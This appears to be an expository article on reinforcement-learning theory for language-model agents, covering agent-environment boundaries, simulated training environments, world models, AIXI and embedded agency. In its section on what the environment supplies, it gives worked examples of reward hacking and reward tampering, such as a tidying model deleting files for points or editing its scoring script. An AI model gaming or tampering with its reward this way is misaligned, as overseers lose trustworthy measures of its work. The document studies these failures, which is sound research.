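# Alignment when an AI system acts, simulates its environment and scores itself

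## The line between agent and environment in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to choose actions that lead to a high total score. In the theory, an agent picks actions, and an environment returns a new situation and a number, the reward, after each one. The theory assumes a fixed line between agent and environment. Engineers have used the method on board games and robot arms, and more recently on language models that operate computers.

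Language models strain that assumption, because one model can now choose an action, predict its result and grade the outcome. Whether the theory still applies to such a system depends on what the environment contributed.

### The loop, with one small example

Suppose a language model must tidy a folder. The folder has three loose files at its top level (an invoice, a photograph and a program log), and the designers want each one in the subfolder where it belongs. The model types commands, which let it move one file at a time or delete several at once. After each command, a script awards one point for every file that has left the top level since the last check.

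The model is the agent, and each command it types is an action. The state is the full condition of the machine at a given moment, that is, every file with its contents and location. A policy is the rule the agent uses to choose actions. It assigns a probability π(a|s) to each action *a* in each state *s*, and training consists of changing this policy. A rollout is one complete run from the first command to the last.

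The usual formal model is the Markov decision process, or MDP. Sutton and Barto, in *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of their standard textbook, build it from a set of states, a set of actions, a set of rewards and one function:

$$p(s', r \mid s, a) = \Pr\{S_t = s', R_t = r \mid S_{t-1} = s, A_{t-1} = a\}$$

For each state and action, the function gives the probability of every possible pair of next state and reward. Given the current state and action, earlier history doesn't change these probabilities. This is the Markov property, which Sutton and Barto treat as a requirement that the state include everything about the past that affects the future. If a command typed an hour ago scheduled a deletion for noon, the state must include that schedule.

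The agent's aim is a high return, the sum of all later rewards with distant ones counting for less:

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots$$

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.9, three correct moves in a row give a return of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71. If the model uses a command to list the folder first, every point arrives one step later and the return drops to 2.439. The value of a state under a policy is the expected return from that state, and solving an MDP means finding the policy with the highest value.

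The listing is usually worthwhile, because the model never receives the state itself, only the text that the last command printed. This situation can be described as a partially observable MDP, or POMDP. *Large Language Models for Sequential Decision-Making* (2026) defines the MDP and the POMDP side by side. The POMDP keeps the states, actions, transitions and rewards, and adds a set of observations and a rule Q(o|s,a), which gives the probability of each observation given the hidden state and the action. The agent can then keep a belief, which is a probability distribution over states, and update it by Bayes' rule. Suppose the name "scan_0417" fits the invoice and the photograph equally well, and a listing shows that the file is small. If 80% of invoices but only 20% of photographs are that small, the probability that the file is the invoice rises from 0.5 to 0.8.

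*The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) matches the two formal models to two ways of training language models. Training a chatbot on people's preferences between replies is treated as an MDP with one step. The prompt is the only state, the reply is the action, and then the episode ends. Training a model to operate a computer is treated as a POMDP with many steps. The model's actions include plain text, which doesn't change the environment, and structured commands, which query a tool or change something. The model's reasoning about where an invoice should go is plain text, and the move command is structured.

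In working code, the line between agent and environment can be just a division between parts of the same text. *A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a set-up in which the model's commands and the environment's replies accumulate in one transcript. A single function call returns both the next state and the reward. The model reads the whole transcript, but the training procedure masks out the environment's words so that only the model's words count towards the loss, the quantity that training minimises.

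### Where the line goes

Sutton and Barto count anything the agent cannot change arbitrarily as part of its environment. This includes a robot's motors and sensors, and likewise a person's muscles. The boundary is "the limit of the agent's absolute control, not of its knowledge". Someone may know exactly how a Rubik's cube works and still be unable to solve it. Similarly, the tidying model may have read the whole checking script, but the script is still part of its environment. Sutton and Barto always place the computation of reward in the environment, even when it physically happens inside the agent's body, because it defines the task and so must be beyond the agent's power to change at will.

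The criterion still allows the line to be drawn in many places. One of their exercises concerns a driver, whose actions could be pressure on the pedals, torque at the tyres, muscle twitches, or decisions about where to go, and they ask whether there is any fundamental reason to prefer one. The tidying model's actions could likewise be keystrokes, commands, or decisions such as "file the invoice" that a lower-level program carries out.

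The mathematical definitions of agent and environment don't determine which side is the agent. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2025) defines an agent as a random function from histories to actions and an environment as a random function from histories to observations. Swapping the set of actions with the set of observations turns every agent into an environment and every environment into an agent. A language model fits either definition, since it can continue a transcript with the next command or with the output that the command would print.

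The line may also move as the agent learns. In *The Agent-Environment Boundary*, Gupta (2024) suggests that the distinction between actions and observations can change as the agent's control and understanding grow. In the folder example, a beginner acts by outputting a string of characters, then observes the file's new location. Once the agent can fully predict what the move command will do, putting the invoice in its subfolder is, for practical purposes, an action. Gupta uses such shifts to define what it means to build knowledge and to connect learning with planning.

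*On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary* (Jiang, 2019) shows that where this line is drawn affects the theory's guarantees. Suppose a task has two equally likely situations and one action, which earns 1 in the first situation and 0 in the second. The learner cannot tell the situations apart, for example because they differ only in a file's extension and a filter strips extensions from file names before the learner reads them. Its only hypothesis is that the action is worth 0.5. If the filter is part of the environment, there is one situation with a random reward, and the hypothesis is exactly right. If the filter is part of the agent, there are two situations, and the hypothesis is wrong by 0.5 in both.

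A standard bound guarantees a value of at least

$$v^* - 2\sqrt{C(\epsilon + \epsilon_{\text{approx}})}$$

where *v*\* is the best achievable value, *C* reflects how well the data cover the possible actions (here 1), ε is the error left over from fitting (here 0), and ε_approx is the mean squared error of the best available hypothesis. With the filter outside, the guarantee is 0.5. With the filter inside, it is 0.5 − 2√0.25 = −0.5. The data, the algorithm and the resulting behaviour are identical. Jiang goes on to give an analysis whose assumptions and bounds come out the same wherever the line goes, so the defect is curable in this instance, but it had been sitting in ordinary theory.

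Jiang's cases all involve redescribing one fixed system, and redescription cannot change how a system behaves. Giving the tidying model permission to write to the folder that holds the checking script changes the system itself, though the diagram on the whiteboard stays the same. The two are easy to confuse because people call both "moving the boundary", but the change to the system is the one that matters for safety.

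In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue that whether a system is an agent at all, and not only where its boundary lies, depends on the observer's reference frame. They define a system as having agency if it has a boundary, originates its own actions, has a goal and adapts its outputs to its inputs in pursuit of that goal. They argue that the observer must make a choice before applying each condition, and that these choices together make up the reference frame. For example, a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees has a goal if the observer counts "set it to 20 degrees" as one. Their argument is philosophical, and they leave open how to define a frame formally and what principle should guide the choice of one. This gap probably matters less for an engineered system, because its designers chose a frame when they specified the actions, observations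 and reward, although that choice doesn't guarantee that the running system conforms to the frame.

### What the environment supplies

The word "environment" refers to several things. *From Pixels to Digital Agents* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning environments, separates the world and its dynamics from the task, meaning the objective, and allows that an environment may even be "implicitly defined within the agent itself". To analyze what can go wrong, it helps to separate three things an environment provides: the results of actions, the reward, and independence from the agent's internals.

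The results of actions most plainly belong to the environment. When the model types a move command, the operating system, which isn't rewarded for either result, moves the file or prints an error. A simulated environment may supply wrong results even when it runs as software separate from the agent. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents*, observe that agents encounter timeouts and partial failures after training in environments where every tool call succeeds immediately. They define the gap as a policy's score in simulation minus its score in the real environment.

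The intended reward is the score that the designers would give if they could see the true state. In the folder example, this is one point for each file in its proper place, with nothing lost. The implemented reward is the score that the agent actually receives, which here is one point for each file no longer at the top of the folder. On the implemented reward, a single command that deletes all three files scores 3, more than the 2.71 for three careful moves.

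Deleting the files is reward hacking, which means getting a high implemented reward, by any route, without doing the intended task. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) gives the familiar example of a cleaning robot that is rewarded for seeing no mess and so shuts its eyes. In the folder example, the script ran exactly as written and had accurate information, but the rule it followed was bad.

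Reward tampering is narrower. It is the kind of reward hacking in which the agent influences the process that produces the reward, and some authors call it wireheading. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, divide it according to what the agent interferes with:

- Reward-function tampering changes the rule that computes the reward, or the feedback that trains this rule. The tidying model opens the script and edits it to award 100 points after every command. If the episode never ends, this is worth 100/(1 − 0.9) = 1,000.
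- Input tampering corrupts the information on which the rule works. If the script reads an index of the folder instead of the folder, the model can leave the files where they are and rewrite the index.

The boundary between tampering and other hacking depends on the designers' intentions, which an MDP leaves out. In a plain MDP, the script is a file in the state, and rewriting it is an ordinary action followed by high reward. Everitt and colleagues therefore say that reward-function tampering cannot be identified in a standard MDP without also specifying which part of the environment counts as the reward function and under what conditions the designers expected it to match their intentions. In their notation, the agent receives R(S_t; Θ_t), where Θ_t is the rule in force at time *t*, while the designers want R(S_t; Θ\*), where Θ\* is fixed. Tampering is influence on Θ_t that breaks the designers'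 conditions.

This also shows how much depends on Sutton and Barto's rule that the reward computation must be beyond the agent's arbitrary control. The rule is sound for stating a problem, but it doesn't stop an agent from altering a file used to compute the reward. Amodei and colleagues point out that even an abstract score in a board game has to be computed physically, in a sensor or a set of transistors, and that an agent with a broad enough range of actions could reach it.

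### Independence, and agents inside the world

The remaining contribution is easy to overlook because it is something that doesn't happen. In the standard loop, the environment does nothing to the agent except send it observations and rewards. Arbital's *Cartesian agent-environment boundary* gives examples that violate this assumption. A psychedelic mushroom produces new sensations but also alters the computation that processes them. An agent that drops an anvil on its own head violates the assumption too. The tidying model could damage itself in a similar way if its delete command can reach the file that holds its weights, the numbers that training adjusted.

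*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) calls an agent dualistic if it stands outside its environment and exchanges only actions and observations with it, as a player does with a video game. An embedded agent is part of the environment it acts on and reasons about. By their account, it has no well-defined input and output channels, is smaller than its environment, can reason about and improve itself, and is made of the same sort of parts as everything around it. Every physical computer running a policy is embedded in this sense. This affects rational choice and learning in many ways, but the question for now is when the dualistic description is accurate enough.

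Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*, define this line precisely. They model the world as a single large computation that follows the same local rule everywhere, like Conway's Game of Life, a grid in which each cell's next state, on or off, depends on its current state and those of its eight neighbours. The agent is a small automaton running inside that computation. They prove that the agent faces an ordinary partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) if, for some number of steps *k*, its input is exactly the part of the world outside its internal state that helps determine that internal state *k* steps later. So an embedded agent can have a proper boundary, depending on what can affect its internal state. Read access to a folder of invoices meets the theorem's condition, but if the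 agent can write to its own weights, its internal state can be changed other than through its input, and the theorem no longer applies.

Less dramatic cases are common. Suppose the tidying model keeps a file of notes and consults it before each command. Harutyunyan, Dabney and Precup (2026), in *Cohering Reinforcement Learning*, discuss a human counterpart from philosophy, a man with Alzheimer's disease whose notebook serves as his memory. They argue that the Markov assumption implies a clean separation of agent from environment, which such cases blur. The conventional reply is to treat the notes as part of the environment and let the agent condition on its entire history of observations, which always satisfies the Markov property. Harutyunyan and colleagues grant that such a state exists, but object that the usual learning methods give little credit to actions, such as note-taking, that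 only serve to prepare a better state. They conclude that reward maximisation alone is insufficient for intelligent behaviour. That is a far larger claim, and the point about notes holds without it and applies to many language-model agents.

All three contributions can now come from the agent itself. A model that predicts what a command would print, without running it, supplies the results of its own actions. A model that grades its own tidying supplies its own reward. The environment is no longer independent of the agent when the model acts on its own weights, notes or copies, or when the same weights choose the action and generate the environment. A mistaken prediction of the move command's output, an inflated grade and an overwritten weights file are different faults, and there is no reason to expect one remedy to fix them all. The question is what fails, in theory and in trained systems,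 when the agent makes each of these contributions itself, and which results still hold.

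## How one language model comes to act, simulate and judge

A language model's input determines whether the model produces a command or the output of a command. The input can also make the model act as a judge. If the tidying model is given a listing of the folder, a command and the question "Is this step correct?", it can continue with "Yes" or "No", and the probability of "Yes" can serve as a score.

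Ordinary code switches between the roles. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) calls this code the harness. It builds each prompt, processes the answer, calls external tools and keeps track of the state between calls. Because the harness controls what goes into every prompt, two roles can run on the same weights but have different context windows (the text a model reads in one call). Two roles can also run on different weights and read the same text.

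### Planning with predicted results

The language model acts as a world model when it predicts what the environment will do after a given action. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) surveys world models that work in text and describes a loop that many planners share. The agent proposes several actions, the world model predicts the result of each, and a scoring rule selects one action. The agent carries out that action and plans again from the real result.

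Hao, Gu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning with Language Model is Planning with World Model*, used a single model for the whole loop and called the method Reasoning via Planning, or RAP. The model was LLaMA-33B, an open model of that year, and they did not train it further. With one prompt, *c*, it samples an action. With another, *c*′, it predicts the next state:

$$a_t \sim p(a \mid s_t, c), \qquad s_{t+1} \sim p(s \mid s_t, a_t, c')$$

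A step's score can draw on the probability the model gave the action when proposing it, how often its repeated predictions of the next state agree, and the probability it gives to "Yes" when grading the step. Designers can also add their own rule, such as counting how many of the goal's conditions the predicted state meets.

One step of foresight is often too little, so RAP uses Monte Carlo tree search, which explores longer sequences and spends most of its effort on the promising ones. At each state *s* the search follows the action with the highest value of

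$$Q(s,a) + w\sqrt{\frac{\ln N(s)}{N(s,a)}}$$

Here *Q* is the value found so far for the action, *N*(*s*) counts visits to the state, *N*(*s*,*a*) counts how often the search has tried the action, and *w* sets how strongly the search favours rarely tried actions. On each pass, the search follows this rule to the edge of the explored tree, prompts the model for new actions and their predicted results, continues from the most promising one to an end, and updates *Q* along the path.

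Suppose the loose invoice has the same name as an older invoice already in the subfolder, and a move overwrites without warning. The model proposes two possible first commands. Command A moves the loose invoice into the subfolder immediately. Command B first moves the older invoice to an archive. The model scores its own proposals, giving A 0.7 and B 0.5 (the numbers are invented), so without search it would choose A. Suppose also that the search looks two steps ahead, values each path at the average score of its steps, and keeps the best value found for each first command, with *w* set to 1.

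1. The first pass follows A. The model predicts that the older invoice will be gone, and the best next command scores only 0.1. The path is worth (0.7 + 0.1)/2 = 0.4.
2. The second pass tries B, because an untried action always takes priority. The model predicts that the older invoice will be safe in the archive, and moving the loose one in then scores 0.9. The path is worth 0.7.
3. Both commands now have the same bonus, √(ln 2) = 0.83. B leads by 1.53 to 1.23, so the third pass explores B again and finds nothing better.
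4. A now stands at 0.4 + √(ln 3) = 1.45 and B at 0.7 + √(ln 3 / 2) = 1.44. The fourth pass returns to A, finds no way to recover the lost file, and the search stops.

The best path starts with B, so the harness sends that command to the real machine. If the model had wrongly predicted that the machine would keep both files instead of overwriting one, A's second step might have scored 0.9, and A's path would have won with 0.8.

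Hao and colleagues tested RAP on Blocksworld, a puzzle about restacking up to five blocks. When LLaMA-33B wrote a plan step by step, it solved 17% of the two-move problems, 2% of the four-move problems and none of the six-move problems. With twenty passes of search, it solved 100%, 88% and 42%. GPT-4, a much stronger model, solved 50%, 63% and 40% without search.

Some of this success came from outside the model. In Blocksworld, the puzzle's rules supply the list of legal moves, and part of the score comes from comparing the predicted arrangement of blocks with the goal. *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (2026), another survey, describes RAP's reward as coming from the same model as the policy. That description fits the method's logic puzzles better, because there the reward is entirely the model's own judgment of each step. On those puzzles, the share of fully correct proofs rose from 64.8% to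 78.8%. On school mathematics problems, ten passes of RAP gave 48.6% correct answers, only slightly more than the 46.8% from a majority vote over ten separate attempts.

Later planners kept the loop and changed its parts. WebDreamer, one of those that Li, Wang and colleagues describe, prompts GPT-4o to predict the web page that each click would produce, and it does worse as it predicts further ahead. In Code World Models, a language model translates the rules of a game into a Python program, and the search then uses that program instead of the language model to simulate the game.

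### Training in a simulated environment

RAP does not change the model's weights. A simulator can also generate the experience a policy learns from, with a language model standing in for the operating system or website. This avoids training on real websites, which are slow to run in bulk and hard to reset, and where some actions are irreversible. The method assumes that language models can simulate feedback accurately enough to train on. According to *EnvSimBench* (2026), this assumption has had surprisingly little scrutiny.

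The systems described here rely largely on a training method called GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization) or on close relatives of it. GRPO runs the same task several times and compares each reward *r* with the rest of its group:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

If one rollout in four receives a reward of 1 and the others receive 0, the successful one gets (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = 1.73 and each failure gets −0.58. Training then makes the actions in the successful rollout more likely and those in the failures less likely. The policy receives no other information about success, so what it learns depends heavily on what assigns the 1.

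*Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training* (Li, Inan and colleagues, 2025) describes Simia-RL, a system in which OpenAI's o4-mini both simulates the environment and judges the result. A smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, takes the actions, and o4-mini responds to each one without access to the real software. The prompt for o4-mini contains the tool specifications, the expected output format, one example rollout and the interaction so far. After the last step, o4-mini assesses whether the task is complete and awards 1 or 0.

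In *Scaling Agent Learning via Experience Synthesis*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained a dedicated simulator for their system, DreamGym, starting from the open model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Before each answer, the simulator receives similar past steps from a store. It reasons about the action's effects, then outputs the next state and the reward, which is 1 at the end of a successful rollout and 0 otherwise. States are short descriptions, such as a list of a page's buttons and links without the underlying code. The simulator's training loss has one term for the reasoning and one for the next state, but no separate term for the reward.

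The same weights also generate new tasks for the policy. DreamGym picks existing tasks whose rewards vary widely across rollouts and prompts the model for harder versions. With eight rollouts, the variance is highest, at 0.25, when four succeed, and zero when all eight do. One model therefore sets the tasks, simulates the results of the policy's actions and scores the outcome. When Chen and colleagues removed task generation, success on a shopping benchmark fell from 63.9% to 57.3%. Removing the simulator's reasoning lowered it further, to 55.8%.

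*Qwen-AgentWorld* (Qwen Team, June 2026) presents two models trained specifically to predict what environments return. They learned from more than ten million recorded interactions in seven kinds of environment, including terminals, search engines and phone screens. When the larger model simulates the environment, a separate model acts as the agent. Designers can instruct the simulator to return partial results or occasional errors. To train search agents, it simulates a fictional world built around a database of invented facts, so the agents cannot answer from memory. The correct answers come from queries to that database, run before any rollout begins.

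Each system is compared with an agent trained in the real environment, which is the benchmark's own software or, for WideSearch, a live search engine. The tests also ran outside the simulators. The WideSearch score measures the accuracy of individual table entries, and the other scores are success rates in per cent. The DreamGym rows are for Qwen2.5-7B trained with GRPO.

| System | Test | Real training | Simulated training |
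|---|---|---|---|
| Simia-RL | Office tasks with two applications | 60.8 | 64.7 |
| Simia-RL | Office tasks with three applications | 28.6 | 34.5 |
| DreamGym | WebShop, online shopping | 66.1 | 68.3 |
| DreamGym | ALFWorld, household tasks in text | 79.8 | 71.0 |
| DreamGym | WebArena-Lite, realistic websites | 6.1 | 12.7 |
| Qwen-AgentWorld | WideSearch, collecting facts from the web | 45.6 | 50.3 |

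Greater accuracy doesn't seem to explain the wins. In the office tasks, the real software printed the same terse error whatever had gone wrong, whereas o4-mini's simulated errors identified the specific problem, such as a meeting that overlapped with a lunch break, so they served partly as instruction. Qwen-AgentWorld's simulated search engine was designed to keep full answers out of its result snippets. Agents trained on it learned to open more pages, going from about 2.5 page extractions per task to 4, while agents trained on the live search engine dropped to 1.5. Opening more pages also helped on the real web.

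The WebArena-Lite result has a different explanation. Chen and colleagues could run only four real servers, some rollouts failed to execute properly, and the benchmark's checker misjudged some tasks. Simulation made training practical on this benchmark, but the real-environment training it was compared with was weak. On WebShop, the other two policy models did slightly better with GRPO training in the real environment, so the results there are close to a tie.

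DreamGym's policies also depended indirectly on real data. They had no contact with the real environments during simulated training, but the simulator was trained on 3,600 to 5,200 recorded rollouts for each environment. On ALFWorld, 5,000 steps of real practice after the simulated training raised the score from 71.0 to 82.4. A run trained entirely in the real environment reached 79.8 after 80,000 steps.

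Simulation alone did not always help. On Tool Decathlon, a test of multi-step work across 32 applications, an agent scored 32.4 before training and 31.5 after training with Qwen-AgentWorld simulating the environments without special instructions. The agent scored 36.1 when the simulator's prompt also described each environment's hidden state and specified which difficulties to introduce. The choice of simulator mattered too. On Claw-Eval, a test of everyday digital work, training with a general-purpose Qwen model as the simulator raised the score by 1.3 points, while training with Qwen-AgentWorld raised it by 4.3.

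### Acting and predicting with the same weights

In a further experiment, the Qwen Team put the agent and the world model into one set of weights. They trained a 35-billion-parameter model only to predict environment outputs, one at a time and with no tool calls, then tested it as an agent without further training. Its score rose from 33.3 to 39.6 on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, and from 64.5 to 67.9 on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs. The gain on Claw-Eval was larger, from 53.6 to 64.9, even though the prediction training contained no data of that kind.

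The model's reasoning suggests how this works. Before acting, the model often wrote down what it expected a command to do. These predictions matched the real output 69.9% of the time before the training and 78.3% afterwards. In one task, a mail server kept rejecting a mailing-list address. Before the training, the model predicted that the server would route the message before checking the recipient, so it adjusted routing settings until time ran out. Afterwards, it predicted the correct order and solved the task by changing the list of recipients.

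The experiment compares the same model before and after prediction training. It has no control model given an equal amount of some other reinforcement learning, so it doesn't isolate better prediction as the cause of the gains, though that explanation is plausible.

The Qwen agent also differs from RAP in the context each role receives. RAP predicts a state in a separate call, and when it scores an action in Blocksworld, it can give the model the current state without the earlier steps. The Qwen agent writes the prediction and the command in one continuous passage, so whatever led the model towards a command is also in its context when it predicts the result.

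### Why a capable agent already has a world model

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under certain conditions, a broadly competent agent has a world model, and that an algorithm can recover it from the agent's choices alone. This holds even if the designer wanted the agent only to act and to leave prediction to something else.

The theorem assumes a fully observed environment with finitely many states and fixed transition probabilities. The agent can get from any state to any other and has at least two actions. It is a deterministic rule that takes the history and a goal and returns an action. A goal is either a sequence of up to *n* sub-goals, such as reaching one state and then another, or a choice between such sequences. For every goal, the agent's probability of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best achievable probability.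 The theorem makes no assumption about the agent's architecture or training.

Let *P* be the true probability that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state, and let *P̂* be the estimate recovered from the policy. Then, for *n* greater than 1,

$$|\hat{P} - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For a transition with a probability of 0.5 and an agent with δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.105 if the agent handles goals with 51 sub-goals, and at most 0.033 if it handles goals with 501. With only two sub-goals, the bound is 0.745, which is too loose to be useful. Even a capable agent's model can miss rare events. For a transition with a probability of 0.01, the bound at 51 sub-goals is 0.021, larger than the probability itself, so the agent might treat the event as impossible.

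The proof works by giving the agent either-or goals and observing which option it chooses. Suppose an unreliable upload succeeds 70% of the time. The agent's goal is either to press a left key and then see at most *k* successes in ten uploads, or to press a right key and then see more than *k*. The probability of at most six successes is 35%, and the probability of at most seven is 62%. A perfect agent therefore presses right for every *k* up to 6 and left from 7 onwards. The switch at seven out of ten shows that it is acting on a probability of about 0.7. Longer sequences give a more precise estimate, while the switching point is less clear for a less competent agent.

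Short-sighted agents are an exception. Richens and colleagues proved that if an agent is optimal only for goals it must reach in the next step, its policy need not contain any information about the transition probabilities, because an action can be the best choice whatever the exact probabilities are. An agent needs a world model only when its goals extend over several steps.

They also tested the extraction in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents failed some goals completely, which breaks the theorem's condition, but the average error of the recovered model still shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√*n*. The condition may therefore be stricter than necessary, at least in small environments.

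Applying the result to language models takes more caution. The proof covers only agents that observe the full state, while the tidying model observes only what its commands print. The theorem shows that the policy encodes a world model, but not that the agent uses it to plan. It also concerns only prediction, so it gives no reason to think that a competent agent also encodes the reward its designers intended. Still, it weakens the assumption that an actor trained with an external simulator doesn't learn to predict its environment itself. The policies trained in Simia-RL and DreamGym have separate weights from their simulators, but they may well have learned to do this.

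### Which parts share weights or text

Roles can share weights without sharing text, and vice versa. In SPICE, a system that Li, Wang and colleagues describe, one model writes questions about a document and also answers them, but it can't see the document when it answers. In Simia-SFT, a companion to Simia-RL, a single model call writes the user's requests, the agent's reasoning and commands, and the environment's replies. A different model then trains on the transcripts.

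Separate sets of weights can also come from the same model. In one of DreamGym's runs, the policy and the simulator both started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, so they may have inherited some of the same errors. In the table, roles that share only text use different weights but read the same transcript of actions and observations.

| Design | Roles on the same weights | Roles that share only text | What stays outside |
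|---|---|---|---|
| RAP | Actor, simulator and judge, with separate prompts | None | The search procedure; in Blocksworld also the legal moves and the comparison with the goal |
| Code World Models | None during play | None | The game program, which a language model wrote beforehand |
| SPICE | Question writer and answerer, with different texts | None | The source document |
| Simia-SFT | User, actor and simulator, in one context window | None | Format checks and the model that later trains on the transcripts |
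| Simia-RL | Simulator and judge | The actor, with the simulator and judge | Tool specifications and the example rollout |
| DreamGym | Simulator, judge and task writer | The actor, with the simulator and judge | Recorded real rollouts |
| Qwen-AgentWorld as simulator | None | Actor and simulator | Task-specific grading criteria, or answers from a database |
| Qwen-AgentWorld as agent | Actor and simulator, in one context window | None | The real environment and the benchmark's tests |

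## Agents that are part of the world they reason about

Whether or not the same weights act, simulate and score, they run on a computer that is part of the world the model acts on. The usual theory of rational choice leaves that computer out. Demski and Garrabrant argue that this omission matters and that nobody has a replacement theory. They describe a dualistic agent, Alexei, who can hold every possible version of his video game in his head. Their embedded agent, Emmy, lives inside her game, so her choices are facts about it like any others.

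### AIXI, the ideal player

Alexei has a mathematical counterpart. AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, is a reinforcement learner with unlimited computing power that starts out knowing nothing specific about its environment. At step *k* it chooses the action

$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{o_k r_k} \dots \max_{a_m} \sum_{o_m r_m} [r_k + \dots + r_m] \sum_{q:\,U(q,\,a_1 \dots a_m) = o_1 r_1 \dots o_m r_m} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

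The formula is easiest to read from the right. Each *q* is a computer program that stands for one possible environment, and *U* is a universal machine, which can run any program. The last sum runs over every program that, given the actions *a*, outputs exactly the observations *o* and rewards *r* under consideration. A program of ℓ(*q*) bits gets a weight of 2 to the power −ℓ(*q*), so simpler environments count for more. The square brackets contain the total reward from now until the final step *m*. In the alternating sums and maxima, the sums average over what the environment might return, and the maxima select the best action at each later step.

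Suppose AIXI is tidying the folder, and only two programs fit everything it has seen. One is a 100-bit program in which moving a file onto another of the same name destroys the older file. The other is a 103-bit program in which the machine keeps both. The shorter program has 2³ = 8 times the weight, so AIXI gives overwriting a probability of 8/9. If such a move then leaves both files intact, AIXI rules out the shorter program.

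No program can compute AIXI, so it serves as a theoretical ideal. It is also flawed as a model of a physical agent, because every *q* receives the actions as input from outside and the formula assumes that AIXI will keep picking the best action at every later step. A program can describe an anvil falling on a computer but not the anvil changing how AIXI chooses, because the choosing happens outside *q*. Wyeth and Hutter (2025) point out in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* that AIXI is harder to compute than any environment it considers, so no *q* can contain AIXI, and the real world, with AIXI's computer in it, is missing from its list of possibilities.

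AIXI can represent its own death in a limited sense, although people often conclude that it cannot. Some of the programs it uses to model its environment stop producing output, so the probabilities it gives to everything it might see next can add up to less than 1. In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) interpret the shortfall as AIXI's estimate of the probability that it is about to die. They prove that, for an agent that maximises reward, dying is equivalent to entering a state where the reward is 0 forever. An agent that knows its true environment therefore avoids death if rewards run from 0 to 1, and seeks it if they run from −1 to 0. AIXI also treats each step it survives as evidence of safety, so its estimate of the risk of death on its actual path falls towards zero whatever the true risk is.

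AIXI can therefore represent the end of its inputs, but not an altered version of itself that keeps acting with a damaged program. A machine that can edit its own files may be more likely to be altered than to stop receiving inputs.

### Choosing between five dollars and ten

AIXI's formula supplies a function that gives the expected reward for each action, and AIXI picks the action with the highest. Emmy has no such function. She takes only one action in one world, and must find some way to work out what would have happened if she had taken another. This is the first of four difficulties that Demski and Garrabrant identify by contrasting the two agents, and they illustrate it with a choice between a five-dollar bill and a ten-dollar bill.

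The agent is a program, A, whose only goal is to get money. It can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and the universe pays out whichever one it takes. A has access to its own code and the code of its universe, and it spends a long time looking for proofs of sentences of the form "if A takes the five, the payoff is *x*, and if A takes the ten, the payoff is *y*". If it finds a proof of one in which *x* is larger than *y*, it takes the five. Otherwise it takes the ten.

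Such a proof can exist. Let P be the sentence "if A takes the five, the payoff is 5, and if A takes the ten, the payoff is 0".

1. Suppose P has a proof. Given enough time, A finds it, and because 5 is more than 0, A takes the five.
2. The universe then pays 5, so the first half of P is true.
3. The second half is true as well. In logic, "if X then Y" holds whenever X is false, and A does not take the ten.
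4. So if P has a proof, P is true. A can itself prove this, since steps 1 to 3 use only the two pieces of code.
5. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic from 1955, covers exactly this situation. If a system can prove that a proof of P would make P true, then it can prove P. In symbols, with □ for "is provable", □(□P → P) → □P.

So P has a proof, A finds it, and A takes the five. A gets the smaller sum even though its belief is true. Because it never takes the ten, experience never corrects it, and more time to think doesn't help.

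The program is a little rigged, as Demski and Garrabrant admit, because it takes the five when it finds a proof and the ten by default. A fairer agent would look for any proof about the payoffs, shortest first, and act on that. In this simple universe it takes the ten. But in a universe that is harder to predict, the straightforward proof gets longer while the misleading one hardly grows, so the agent can find the misleading one first.

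The same problem arises when an agent reasons with probabilities. If it is certain it won't take the ten, it gives that action a probability of zero, and the expected payoff given the action is 0/0, which is undefined. Adding some doubt makes the expected payoff well defined, but it can still be misleading. Suppose an agent always turns left unless a cosmic ray damages its circuits. Given that it turns right, it is probably broken, so it expects turning right to go badly and keeps turning left only because of that expectation.

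A practical remedy is to make the agent try every action now and then, at moments it can't predict. This usually gives it realistic expectations, but can still mislead it when others can predict its behavior. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an applicant for a security guard job whose interviewer can read the applicant's source code. Random trials would show the applicant only what follows a single theft, which might go unpunished, and not that a settled disposition to steal would lose it the job.

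The result about A is a theorem, but it concerns one peculiar kind of program. The general problem of what "what if" should mean for an agent that can predict itself has only been stated informally. People take the ten dollars without trouble, which Demski and Garrabrant regard as a sign that human decision-making involves something nobody has yet written down.

### Modelling a world that contains the model

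Bayesian learning starts with a list of possible worlds and shifts weight towards those that predict well. Most of its guarantees assume that the true world is on the list, a condition called realizability. An agent smaller than its world can't store a full description of that world. The description would also have to include the agent and the description stored inside the agent.

One guarantee still holds even if every predictor on the agent's list is wrong. If the agent gives a predictor an initial weight of 1/1,000, the agent's own forecast gives any sequence of events at least 1/1,000 of the probability that the predictor gives it. On a logarithmic scale, the agent therefore falls behind that predictor by at most about 10 bits, however long the sequence.

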